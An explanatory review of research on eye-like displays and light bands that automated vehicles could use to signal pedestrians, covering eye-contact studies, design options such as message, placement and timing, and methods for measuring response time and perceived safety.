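# Eye-like displays and pulsing light bands as signals from automated vehicles to pedestrians: design options and evidence

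## What does a pedestrian lose when a car has no driver?

An automated vehicle is one that drives itself without anyone on board having to watch the road. This corresponds to Level 4 or 5 on the 0-to-5 automation scale set by the engineering body SAE International. Because such a vehicle may have no driver, or someone in the driver's seat who is reading or asleep, researchers and car makers have proposed signals for the people outside it. Any light, display, sound or projection that does this job is called an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Two much-studied designs are the eye display, a pair of mechanical or on-screen eyes whose gaze can turn towards a pedestrian, and the light band, a strip of lamps on the vehicle's body that signals through colour, position or animation. The band might pulse, for example, while the vehicle is stopping for someone.

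Eye-like displays and pulsing light bands are both based on the idea that human drivers give pedestrians something useful, which is lost when nobody is driving. The evidence on how much drivers give pedestrians is mixed.

A pedestrian stands at the kerb of a two-lane street with no traffic lights or zebra crossing as a car approaches at 50 km/h. The pedestrian can cross at once, wait for the car to pass, or wait to see whether it yields, meaning that it slows or stops to let the pedestrian go first. Some of the information for this decision comes from vehicle movement cues, which are the car's speed, its distance and whether it is braking. Every car gives these cues, whether or not anyone intends it. The rest comes from deliberate signals, such as a flash of the headlights, a wave, a nod or a look. A driverless car still gives movement cues, but it has nobody inside to wave, nod or look at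 the pedestrian.

### What people go by today

Drivers and pedestrians rarely signal to each other deliberately. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same piece of road at about the same time. Fewer than 1% of the drivers sounded the horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. The researchers also questioned 144 people who had just crossed. Around half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, but 27% of the pedestrians reported that the driver had returned their eye contact. The observers had planned to record eye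 contact too, but dropped the category after pilot runs because they could not tell when it had happened.

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) found in *Agreeing to Cross* that more than 90% of pedestrians show their intention to cross by visibly paying attention to traffic, mostly by looking at the approaching vehicle. Pedestrians nodded or gestured with their hands in 15% of cases, often to thank the driver or let the driver go first.

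Lee and colleagues observed only streets with a 50 km/h limit, and they warn that people may signal more at lower speeds, at close quarters, or when both sides have stopped and neither knows who goes first. *Analysis of driver and pedestrian gesture use in the Boston area* (2025) is consistent with this. In its video of drivers who yielded to pedestrians, gestures were more common where the right of way was unclear than where rules settled it. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, report that Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) found a two-way exchange of cues in 60% of encounters between American drivers and pedestrians. Those cues include movement and gaze as well as waving, so the figure does not contradict the small share of gestures in Europe.

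### Can a pedestrian see the driver's eyes?

A pedestrian loses the chance to make eye contact with a driver. Lee and colleagues note that road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta have all told pedestrians to do this.

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested the assumption with photographs of one car, a Lincoln MKZ. They took the pictures from a pedestrian's eye height, in nine kinds of light and at six distances between 5 and 30 metres. The driver looked ahead in some pictures and at the camera in others, and in some the seat was empty. Two groups of 180 people then judged the pictures online. One group said whether there was a driver, and the other said where the driver was looking.

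Before the test, 66% of participants said that they try to make eye contact when they cross without traffic lights, and 79% believed that a pedestrian can see through a windscreen well enough to do it. When they were shown pictures, they could not tell whether anyone was in the driver's seat in 71% of answers, or where the driver was looking in 87%. Even at 5 metres, 60% of answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see", and at 15 metres 91% were. When participants did judge where the driver was looking, they were right 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After the test, only 53% still believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through the windscreen.

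AlAdawy and colleagues use timing to connect the picture results to pedestrians' behaviour. At 20 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 3.3 seconds, which they take to be a shorter gap than pedestrians accept. Anyone who steps out in front of such a car must therefore have decided while it was more than 30 metres away, when almost nobody can see a driver, let alone the driver's eyes. On their account, people decide from the car's movement and explain the decision to themselves afterwards. If they look at the windscreen and the car slows, they believe it slowed because they looked.

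This reasoning is strongest for a car that keeps its speed. A car that brakes evenly from 20 mph to a stop over the same 30 metres takes twice as long, about 6.7 seconds, and spends the second half of that time within 7.5 metres of its stopping point. At that range some people think they can make out the driver's gaze. Still photographs also don't show a driver's head turning, which a person at the kerb might notice without seeing the eyes.

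### Where pedestrians look

*Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a study from TU Eindhoven, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 26 people looked as a car with a human driver approached, slowed and yielded. While the car was far off, people looked at the surroundings or at the road ahead of it. As it came closer, their gaze moved to the windscreen. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian gaze pattern before crossing road in a naturalistic traffic setting*, report that the windscreen became the main place people looked in the Eindhoven experiment when the car was between 20 and 5 metres away.

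Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in heavier traffic. They had 17 students stand beside a six-lane road in Xi'an and, for safety, turn their backs when they would have crossed. The students spent 53% of their looking time on motor vehicles. Of that time, 23% went to the nearer headlight and 16% to the bumper, and the windscreen became one of the main targets only when the vehicle was between 15 and 5 metres away. Unlike the car in Eindhoven, which was giving way, the cars in Xi'an were passing at a steady 30 to 50 km/h and mostly had no reason to stop, so there was little to learn from a driver's face.

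A parking garage is a third kind of place, with slow cars and no clear right of way. In late 2018, De Winter, Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked supermarket customers in Delft to walk through one, and got usable recordings from 36 of them (*How do pedestrians distribute their visual attention*, 2021). The ground and the backs of parked cars each drew about 20% of the looks, approaching cars 8.8%, wheels 6.8%, and the drivers of approaching cars 3.2%.

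Wheels drew twice as many looks as drivers, but 72% of the looks at wheels went to parked cars, where a wheel that begins to turn is an early warning. Only a fifth went to the wheels of approaching cars. That is about 1.3% of all looks, less than half the share that went to those cars' drivers. When people looked at an approaching car, about a quarter of their looks landed on the driver, and these lasted longer than looks at most other things (195 milliseconds, against 121 to 144). De Winter and colleagues conclude that pedestrians try to read the driver, even if they could get by without doing so. One person sorted all the looks into categories and nobody checked that coding independently, so small differences between the shares deserve little weight.

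None of these recordings shows that the driver looked back, because that would require both people to wear the glasses. *From sight to insight*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Onkhar, 2025), describes such a set-up with 30 pedestrians and a stationary car. It counts eye contact when each person looks within 4 degrees of the other's eyes, a threshold that still needs testing in ordinary traffic.

### What the look is worth when people can see it

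In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) showed 1,835 people, most of them in Venezuela, animated videos of a car approaching at 13 km/h, in which the driver was clearly visible. Viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The driver's head turned towards the viewer at different moments, or never. As the car came to a stop, 50% of viewers were holding the key if the driver had turned to look at them when the braking began, compared with 31% if the driver had not yet looked at them.

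The car's movement still mattered most. Eye contact made little difference while the car kept its speed, and when the car pulled away again, people began to let go of the key within about a quarter of a second, whatever the driver was doing. Eye contact could also have an effect more easily here than on most streets, because the car approached slowly and the view was zoomed in.

An attentive driver may make pedestrians feel safer without changing when they cross. Onkhar and colleagues describe two earlier Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a hidden person drives a car that appears automated. In one, by Faas, Stange and Baumann (2021), 65 pedestrians felt safer when the person in the driver's seat made eye contact than when that person read a newspaper, but they did not start to cross at a measurably different time. In the other, by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), 24 pedestrians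 made up their minds at about the same moment whether the apparent driver was attentive or distracted.

Pedestrians can also influence drivers by looking at them. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a French field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues (2015), in which more drivers stopped at a crossing when the pedestrian looked them in the eyes than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. A pedestrian loses that influence when nobody is driving, unless the vehicle's software takes the pedestrian's gaze into account.

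### When the seat is empty

Many people do not notice that a driver is missing. Lee and Domeyer summarise two Wizard-of-Oz experiments from 2025. At a German junction with traffic lights, Harkin and colleagues found that only 18.7% of the road users they questioned had recognised the car as automated. People turned their heads towards it more often than towards an ordinary car, but did not report feeling less safe. In the Netherlands, Berge and colleagues found that 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted, and more than 90% did once they were told to look. In an older experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016), 80% of the pedestrians interviewed were aware that the seat looked empty, but most of them decided what to do from the car's movement alone.

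A small Japanese experiment suggests otherwise. In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (Liu, Hirayama and colleagues, 2020), ten people met a robotic wheelchair at walking pace, twenty times with a rider and then twenty times empty, while an experimenter secretly held a remote control. The participants found the empty wheelchair's intentions harder to understand, and six of the ten looked at it for significantly longer, although the rider had never signalled to them either. The empty wheelchair always came second, and the instructions' warning of some risk may itself have made people watch it.

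### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Some researchers conclude that an automated vehicle needs a substitute for eye contact with a driver. Pedestrians seek eye contact and feel safer when they get it, especially at short distances and when the car's movement is ambiguous. Onkhar ranks it as a "should-have", a weaker cue than movement and not essential for crossing, but worth replacing for comfort. On this view, pedestrians may be reassured by believing that someone has noticed them, even though glare often hides the driver's eyes. De Winter and colleagues add a use unrelated to reassurance. A signal could warn pedestrians a few seconds before a stationary car pulls away, which no movement cue can do.

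Others hold that pedestrians can already get most of what they need from a vehicle's movement. AlAdawy and colleagues expect an automated vehicle to handle most encounters by accelerating and braking as people expect, often without the pedestrian noticing that there is no driver. Moore and colleagues (2019), whose argument Onkhar and colleagues dispute, went further and called eHMIs superfluous. The point about reassurance can also support this view, because if people feel noticed by a driver they cannot see, a driverless car may reassure them just as well, at least until they learn which cars have no driver.

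Both sides agree that a car's movement is the main cue for pedestrians. They disagree about how often movement leaves pedestrians in doubt, and whether a lamp or a pair of eyes would resolve that doubt or give people one more thing to misread. Experiments that add a signal to a braking car are directly relevant, but they need an agreed standard of success. After a decade of such research, Lee and Domeyer still call the need for eHMIs unclear because there are no clear measures for judging them.

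## What choices does a designer of such a signal have?

The designer of a signal for an automated vehicle must choose its message, appearance and position, when it starts and whom it addresses. Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020), in *Taming the eHMI jungle*, classified 70 proposals from before June 2019 by 18 features, including these. The proposals came from carmakers, patents, universities and independent designers. Only 20 had been tested with people, always with one vehicle and one road user, so how often a feature appears shows what designers favoured but is weak evidence of what works. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a more recent picture based on 620 publications from 2014 to mid-2025.

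### What to tell the pedestrian

A vehicle approaching someone at the kerb could give four main kinds of message:

- A driving-mode message shows only that the automated system is driving. The usual form is a marker lamp, which stays lit whatever the vehicle is about to do.
- A detection message shows that the vehicle has perceived the pedestrian.
- An intention message shows what the vehicle will do next, such as stop.
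- An instruction message tells the pedestrian what to do, such as walk.

Dey and colleagues found intention messages in 56% of the proposals, advice or instructions in 29%, and a separate signal for driving mode in 23%. Many proposals combined several kinds of message. A few offered something else, such as a countdown or the vehicle's intended path.

A signal that the vehicle has detected a pedestrian is the closest substitute for a driver's returned look, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle will stop. In *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) asked ten people with interface design experience to sketch signals for a crossing. All 34 designs showed the vehicle's intention, and 22 also showed that it had detected the pedestrian. The researchers then built four prototypes. Ten people tried them in a corridor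 with a remote-controlled Segway, and another ten tried them in a parking lot with a car whose driver was supposedly there only to collect data. Six people in the Segway group and seven in the car group thought intention was more important than detection. One explained that you expect a driver who has seen you to slow down, but can't be sure of it.

Groups of ten are too small to settle the ranking, and other people have ranked the two the opposite way. In a survey by Merat and colleagues (2018), described in Rouchitsas and Alm's *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2019), pedestrians and cyclists at live demonstrations of a Level 4 vehicle cared more about whether it had detected them than about what it was going to do. Tran and colleagues (2026) still list the ranking among the field's disagreements.

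A vehicle that displays instructions to pedestrians may give unsafe ones, because its sensors can miss other traffic. Suppose a car on a two-lane street stops and displays WALK while another car, which its sensors have missed, approaches in the far lane. A pedestrian who follows this mistaken instruction may be hit. If the first car had displayed WILL STOP, the message would still be true, because it concerns only that car. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, add that such an error could have legal consequences. Rouchitsas and Alm also object that several pedestrians near the same vehicle may need to do different things. In 2018 Volvo advised against instructing other road users, and in 2026 Tran and colleagues described this as the consensus of the reviews they compared.

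On the other side, pedestrian traffic lights already tell people when to walk, and people seem to find instructions easier to follow than descriptions.

### Whose viewpoint to take

Researchers call a message egocentric when it is expressed from the pedestrian's viewpoint, as WALK is, and allocentric when it describes the vehicle, as WILL STOP does. Instructions are egocentric, while messages about driving mode, detection or intention are normally allocentric.

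In an online survey around New Year 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues compared messages written from the pedestrian's viewpoint with messages written from the car's. They showed 1,319 people from 75 countries a photograph of an approaching car with a display on its front and asked whether they would feel safe to cross. With WALK in green letters, 85.6% answered yes, compared with 69.5% for WILL STOP in green and 24.7% for a blank green panel. The pedestrian's viewpoint had no such advantage in warnings, where 73.6% answered no to a green DON'T WALK and 73.5% to a green WON'T STOP. So the instruction helped only when it told people they could cross, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

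These answers measure how persuasive the words were, because a still photograph does not show speed or braking and the respondents had little else to judge by. Feeling safe while looking at a picture does not mean a pedestrian would be safe on a street.

People also decide faster when the message is worded from the pedestrian's viewpoint. In a master's thesis at Delft, *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, Reiff (2020) showed 103 people photographs of a car displaying one of six messages. They decided faster, and agreed with each other more, when the message was WALK or DON'T WALK than when it was BRAKING or DRIVING. The other two, GO and STOP, could refer to either the car or the pedestrian. GO encouraged people to cross and STOP discouraged them, so on the whole they took the words as addressed to themselves. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) published the experiment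 as a journal article.

Signals without words have the same ambiguity. A green lamp on a car could mean "you may go" or "I am going". Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a survey by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which participants associated a steady green light with a moving vehicle, although the designers meant it to show that the vehicle was waiting.

An allocentric message describes the vehicle, which limits what its maker has promised but may do much less to limit what pedestrians infer. Most respondents who saw WILL STOP felt safe to cross, and Dey and colleagues note that a pedestrian can take a yielding message as an invitation to cross.

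### Lamps, faces, words or pictures

Most designers have chosen abstract lights. Dey and colleagues classified 70 proposals and found that 48 used abstract visual signals, 20 used symbols such as arrows or zebra stripes, 16 used text and 10 had human-like features. The most common design was a plain light band, with 25 proposals, while only four used eyes. Light-based designs remained the most common in the count by Tran and colleagues, with 163 papers, compared with 153 on screens, 47 on human-like designs and 37 on projections onto the road.

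Cost and ease of fitting probably explain much of this. Dey and colleagues judged that 45 of the proposals, including light bands, could use technology already widely available in cars. Eyes and road projections would need equipment that exists but would have to be added.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues surveyed people about 28 images, videos and patent drawings of signals that companies had published by September 2018. Respondents generally found the signals with text clearest. Among those without text, a zebra crossing projected onto the road did well, and lights were relatively unclear. Up to 8% of respondents described a signal as a sensor or as scanning, especially when it used lights. The clearest concept combined eyes with the words "Go ahead", whereas human-like designs without that text got middling ratings. The comparison was loose because some companies presented their ideas in polished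 videos and others in patent drawings.

Text needs a large, bright display, is hard to read at a distance or in rain, and excludes young children and people who don't know the language. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario*, found that Spanish speakers were more persuaded by messages in Spanish than in English. A lamp can be small, and pedestrians may notice it without looking straight at it, but they have to learn what it means, which is harder if every manufacturer chooses a different code.

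Human-like designs include eyes, smiles, waving hands and virtual drivers. They draw on people's habit of reading one another, and their advocates expect pedestrians to trust them more readily than a lamp. Jaguar Land Rover built a prototype with large eyes that sought out pedestrians, and the Swedish engineering firm Semcon proposed a car that smiles when it is going to yield. An older robot experiment by Torta and colleagues (2012), cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt. The robot tried to get older people's attention by several methods, including sound and waving, and eye contact drew the slowest responses. However, attracting attention is a different task from reassuring someone who is already watching the car.

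The prototypes that Mahadevan and colleagues built in 2018 included both an eye-like display and a light band. The eye-like display was an animated face whose eyes ended up following the participant, and it was paired with a phone that vibrated when it was safe to cross. Half of the Segway group and six of the ten people in the car group named this prototype the least effective of the four. That is weak evidence about eyes on their own, because people disliked the vibration, which some weren't sure they had felt. The light band did better, with six people in the Segway group choosing it as the best cue for detection and seven as the best for intention. But they had a sheet explaining what each colour meant, which pedestrians on a street would not have.

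### Where on the vehicle

The windscreen (20) was the most common place for the signal in the proposals that Dey and colleagues classified, ahead of the bumper (12) and the roof and grille (11 each). Many pedestrians also look there as a yielding car comes close. But a display there can block the occupants' view and that of cameras mounted behind the glass.

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces*, Eisma, van Bergen and colleagues (2020) tested five positions for a signal: on the roof, on the windscreen, on the grille, above the wheels, and projected onto the road. Each of 61 participants watched 36 animations of cars and held down the spacebar for as long as they felt safe to cross. The signal changed to "Waiting" with a walking symbol 1.2 seconds before the car began to slow, or showed "Driving" if the car was not going to slow. Signals on the roof, windscreen and grille did best. Those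 above the wheels and on the road did worse, but still better than no signal.

How much any display improves on no signal depends partly on how Eisma and colleagues scored the task. They counted how long participants held the key in the three seconds after the display changed. The car began to brake only 1.2 seconds into that period, so a car without a display gave people nothing to react to until then. The comparison between display positions is fairer because every display changed at the same moment.

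Displays above the wheels did relatively well when the car came round a corner, because the roof, windscreen and grille were out of sight. Eye-tracking showed that people looked back and forth between the car and the projection, which divided their attention. Eisma and colleagues concluded that a vehicle needs displays on more than one side.

A later geometric analysis supports the same advice. In *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2025) placed 15 kinds of vehicle, from a motorcycle to a double-decker bus, in a virtual street. They ran 57 simulations for each, with other vehicles blocking the view in different arrangements. A virtual camera on the pavement, set at heights from 1 to 1.8 metres to represent children and adults, recorded which points on the vehicle's front and sides were visible. They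 scored each part of the vehicle from 0 to 7 by how often its most visible point was in view.

Between 5 and 25 metres away, the front wheels scored highest on average (4.35), followed by the front wings, which are the panels around those wheels (4.07), the headlights (3.73) and the side mirrors (3.72). Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon recommend displays on at least two of the windscreen, the front wings and the side mirrors. Their scores cover only lines of sight. A visible part can still be too small, too dim or too far from where people look, which may be why the wheels scored highest here but did poorly with the participants in 2020, who mostly had a clear view of the front of the car.

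### When it starts and whom it addresses

Timing gets much less attention than appearance. None of the 70 proposals specified what would make the signal change, or how long before or after a visible change in the vehicle's speed it would do so. Tran and colleagues found only 12 papers on timing among the 563 that dealt mainly with eHMIs.

A signal that starts before the car brakes gives pedestrians information they cannot yet get from the car's movement. With the 1.2-second lead that Eisma and colleagues used, a car at 50 km/h covers about 17 metres while pedestrians have only the signal to rely on. If the car then fails to slow, they have been misled. Starting the signal when braking begins avoids most of this risk, but the signal then largely repeats what the car's movement shows, and mainly helps by making gentle braking easier to notice.

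A designer can also change the message in stages. On the light band that Mahadevan and colleagues first built, red meant that the vehicle would not stop, blinking blue that it had detected the pedestrian, green that it had come to a complete halt, and purple that it was about to start again. This code gives pedestrians clearance to cross only once the vehicle has stopped, but they must learn four colours. Among the 70 proposals, 20 signalled that the vehicle was about to move off, but only three changed how they presented information as the vehicle came closer.

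The last choice is between announcing a message to everyone and directing it at particular people. Dey and colleagues found that 47 of the 70 proposals only announced messages to everyone. Eyes typically address one person at a time. Trackers, which move a lit segment along a band to stay level with a pedestrian, fall in between because they can follow several people but not a crowd. In general, the more precisely a signal picks out one person, the fewer people it can serve, and bystanders may still think a message meant for someone else is for them.

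An eye display and a pulsing light band differ on almost every one of these choices. The table gives the usual version of each.

| Decision | Eye display | Pulsing light band |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Detection, with intention to yield added in some designs | Intention to yield |
| Viewpoint | Allocentric ("the car has seen you"), though directed at one person | Allocentric, though people may take its colour as an instruction |
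| Form | Human-like, based on a familiar social cue | Abstract, so people have to learn the code |
| Place | Front of the vehicle, at the headlights, grille or windscreen; hard to see from the side | Almost anywhere, including several sides at once |
| Start | When the vehicle has detected a pedestrian and can turn its gaze to them | When the vehicle decides to stop, before or during braking |
| Addressee | One person at a time | Everyone in view, unless a lit segment follows one person |

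## How do studies measure response time and perceived safety?

Researchers show participants an approaching vehicle, real or simulated, and measure their response time and perceived safety. Response time is the time from a defined start point until a participant signals, or acts on, a decision to cross. Perceived safety is how safe a participant reports feeling, either in a questionnaire or by holding down a button for as long as crossing feels safe. Both measures depend on where the test takes place and what participants have to do.

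### Where the tests take place

In an online video test, people watch a car approach on their own screens and press a key. Researchers can recruit hundreds of participants and show all of them the same approach. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransCAVE-E* that the car's path and signal are fixed in advance, so the car can't respond to the viewer. The viewer is also in no danger. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) defends the method by citing research in which people's estimates of a car's arrival time were consistent between video and real life.

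A virtual reality headset surrounds the participant with a simulated street. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) examined 31 headset experiments published between 2010 and 2020. Participants walked across the street in 23 of them and only indicated a response in the other eight. Headsets' narrow field of view and limited sharpness can make distances hard to judge. The review also cites findings that people in virtual reality overestimate vehicle speeds, accept shorter gaps and take more risks, since no car can hurt them. In the headset experiment *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), one of the 30 participants was hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which the virtual car was not stopping for pedestrians, and the researchers excluded that person's data.

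A walk-in simulator, often called a CAVE, is a room with the street projected onto its surfaces. Ye and colleagues say it gives participants more space to move and lets them cross more naturally than other simulators do. Like virtual reality, it is safe and lets researchers control the conditions, but it needs a dedicated room that participants have to travel to.

Test-track studies expose participants to the size, sound and braking of a real car, but researchers have less exact control and must limit the danger. In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) used a car approaching at only 20 km/h and had to discard runs in which it braked unusually. Some experimenters do not let participants cross. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises an earlier experiment for this, because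 it removed the participants' exposure to risk.

The most realistic setting is a public street with a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, which looks driverless but has a hidden driver. For *Predictors of cyclists and pedestrians behavior in interactions with turning automated vehicles*, researchers sent such a car through turns at a junction in Munich, filmed people who did not know about the experiment, and questioned them after they had crossed. On a public street, researchers cannot choose the participants or control other traffic, and they cannot deliberately drive at someone who may step out. The disguise can also fail, which lost Joisten and colleagues three of 21 participants when they used a hidden driver on their test ground.

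### How much the setting changes the answer

Two direct comparisons suggest that the test setting strongly affects the results, though they disagree about the direction. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* (Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, 2020) presented the same ways of driving, with no added signal, to 34 people with a Wizard-of-Oz car, 37 in a virtual reality headset and 46 on video. When the car clearly yielded, most people understood it in every setting. Participants would have crossed in 52% of answers with the real car, 62% in the headset, 67% for videos of the real car and 85% for videos of the virtual one. People therefore seem more willing to cross when the car is less real. But the group that met the real car was also older, averaging 41 years against 27 in the headset group and 31 in the video group, which may explain part of the difference.

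Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, found that people were more cautious in virtual reality than at a real crossing. Eighteen people used a crossing at the University of Alcalá in Spain and an exact virtual copy of it. When the car had no signal, people in the headset let it come closer before deciding to cross, and they felt less safe. Most of this difference disappeared when the car had a light signal on.

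Testing in virtual reality can make a signal look more useful than it is. In one comparison, when the car braked hard, the signal led people to cross earlier in a headset but not at a real crossing. One likely reason is that braking is harder to see in a headset, so a signal lamp helps more there. A benefit measured only in virtual reality may therefore come partly from the signal making up for the headset's limits.

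### One key press

The simplest measure is a single key press at the moment crossing feels safe. Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues (2026), in *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it with online videos to compare three sets of signals on an automated bus. Like many researchers, they treat a quicker press as a sign that people understood the signal faster, but they acknowledge that it also reflects how safe or comfortable people feel.

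Before pressing, a participant has to notice the signal, work out what it means, believe it and feel comfortable with the remaining gap. Two people might both understand after two seconds that the bus is going to stop, but if one presses at once and the other waits three more seconds to see it brake, their response times will be two and five seconds. One of Cumbal's participants wrote that the blue lights gave no feeling that it was safe to cross, and so waited until the bus was visibly braking. Researchers cannot tell from the press whether that person misread the lights or understood them and didn't trust them.

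Fuest and colleagues asked participants to press a button when they recognised what the car was going to do, and separately recorded whether they would cross. When the real car clearly yielded, all 62 answers about its intention were correct, but in 30 of those cases the participant would not have crossed. If participants had instead pressed the button when they felt safe, those in the 30 cases would have seemed slow to understand the car's intention.

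When participants are asked to press once they feel safe, someone who never feels safe never presses. Cumbal and colleagues removed 13 of their 131 participants for missing two or more presses, which they took as a sign of inattention. Some of the 13 may have been cautious instead, and removing cautious people makes every signal look more persuasive.

### A button held down

Onkhar and colleagues and Eisma and colleagues had people hold a button for as long as crossing felt safe, so the measure also records when they lose confidence. Joisten and colleagues found that when a car yields, people typically hold the button while it is far away, let go as it comes closer, and press again once it is clearly slowing. A signal can help by reducing this temporary loss of confidence.

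Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the share of the approach during which people held the button, and must decide how to weight its parts. Joisten and colleagues scored the approach from 40 metres to 2 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, so every metre counted equally, although a braking car spends much longer on the last metres than on the first. If their car braked evenly from 20 km/h, the stretch from 10 metres to 2 metres made up about 21% of the scored distance but about 36% of the time. The signal with more information seemed to help in that stretch, but the overall score showed no reliable difference between the two signals they tested. Scoring by time would have given that stretch more weight.

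### Stepping off the kerb

Where participants can walk, researchers usually measure crossing initiation time, the delay before a person starts to cross, but they start timing at different events. Suppose a car begins to brake two seconds after it comes into view and stops at six seconds, and a pedestrian steps off at five seconds. The response time is five seconds from first sight, three seconds from the start of braking, and minus one second from the stop. All three starting points are defensible, but results based on different ones cannot be averaged together. Tran and colleagues found the same problem with crossing time, which one team measured from the car's first braking and another from the pedestrian's first step.

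Researchers also have to judge when the interval ends, because people seldom stand still and then set off. Martín Serrano and colleagues used video to identify the moment of decision. This was the first frame with visible movement for people who had stopped, the frame in which they sped up again for people who had only slowed down, and the moment they saw the vehicle for people who walked on at a steady pace.

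The same people can give very different results when they walk and when they press a button. In the headset part of the experiment by Fuest and colleagues, 37 people did both. When the car yielded in an ambiguous way, 30% misread it in the button task, but only 3% did when they walked. Walkers can wait until the car's behaviour is clear, while people pressing a button are trying to identify early what the car will do.

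### The share who cross before the car stops

An average response time can fall at a moment when few people actually cross. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues found two peaks in when people crossed. In 41% to 47% of trials people crossed while the car was still more than 39 metres away, and in many others they waited until it had nearly or completely stopped. The researchers therefore looked at the crossings between the peaks, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and its intention was still unclear.

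*Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) makes a similar separation, reporting how often people cross early in front of a yielding car, how often they accept the gap in front of a car that keeps going, and how long they take to start in each case. Very early crossings are of little use for judging a signal. In 118 of 3,000 trials in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed while the car was far away and had not yet shown whether it would yield. Including these presses lowers the average response time for reasons unrelated to the design.

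### Rating scales and questionnaires

Of the 31 headset experiments in the review by Tran and colleagues, 28 used questionnaires or ratings, 12 assessed perceived safety and eight assessed trust. To measure perceived safety, researchers usually ask a question such as how safe the participant felt, answered on a five- or seven-point scale. Trust is harder to measure. Some teams use a single rating, which covers only one aspect of trust, and others use longer questionnaires that differ between teams, so their scores are not comparable.

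User-experience questionnaires are broader still. In the short version that Cumbal and colleagues used, participants rate a design on eight scales between opposite words, such as confusing and clear. Half of the scales concern whether the design is useful and easy to use, and the other half whether it is interesting or inventive. A striking projection on the road can therefore score well partly because it is new. Cumbal and colleagues found that two of their designs differed by 1.23 standard deviations on this questionnaire but by only 0.23 in response time.

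### Why some cars must not stop

If every car in an experiment stops, pressing early is always correct, so participants can ignore the signal and still get faster with each trial as they learn that the car will wait. The researcher also cannot tell whether a signal helps people recognise a yielding car or makes them readier to walk out in front of any car. Including non-yielding trials, in which the car does not stop and crossing would be an error, lets the researcher distinguish these effects.

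Tran and colleagues found that the car always yielded in five of 31 experiments and sometimes did not yield in 22. In some of the five, it always yielded because traffic law required it to stop or because the signal was only meant to show that crossing was safe. The cars also always stopped in the test trials of Martín Serrano and colleagues, as did the bus in Cumbal's videos.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a way to score both kinds of trial together. It assumes that each approaching car gives a pedestrian an impression of how likely it is to stop, and that the pedestrian crosses if the impression is strong enough. Impressions vary from one approach to the next, so cars that are not stopping sometimes look as if they are. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from yielding cars and the average impression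 from non-yielding cars, measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of yielding cars that people cross in front of, and F is the share of non-yielding cars that they cross in front of. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of car apart.

In an invented example, people cross in front of 60% of yielding cars and 5% of non-yielding cars when there is no signal. With a signal, these figures rise to 85% and 10%.

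- Without the signal, d' = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.90, allowing for rounding.
- With the signal, d' = z(0.85) − z(0.10) = 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32.

| Invented case | Cross before yielding cars | Cross before non-yielding cars | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Signal | 85% | 10% | 2.32 |
| People only become more willing to cross | 85% | 19.4% | 1.90 |
| Signal adds no dangerous crossings | 85% | 5% | 2.68 |

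The signal helps people distinguish yielding cars from non-yielding ones. If it had only made them more willing to cross, an increase to 85% crossing before yielding cars would have come with 19.4% crossing before non-yielding cars, rather than 10%. But dangerous crossings still doubled, from 50 to 100 per 1,000 encounters with a non-yielding car. An experiment in which every car yields would have shown only the rise from 60% to 85%.

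Whether the extra early crossings justify the extra dangerous ones depends on how often cars fail to yield, which d' does not measure. If 990 of every 1,000 cars yield, the signal produces about 500 extra early crossings for each extra dangerous one, but if only half yield, it produces about five.

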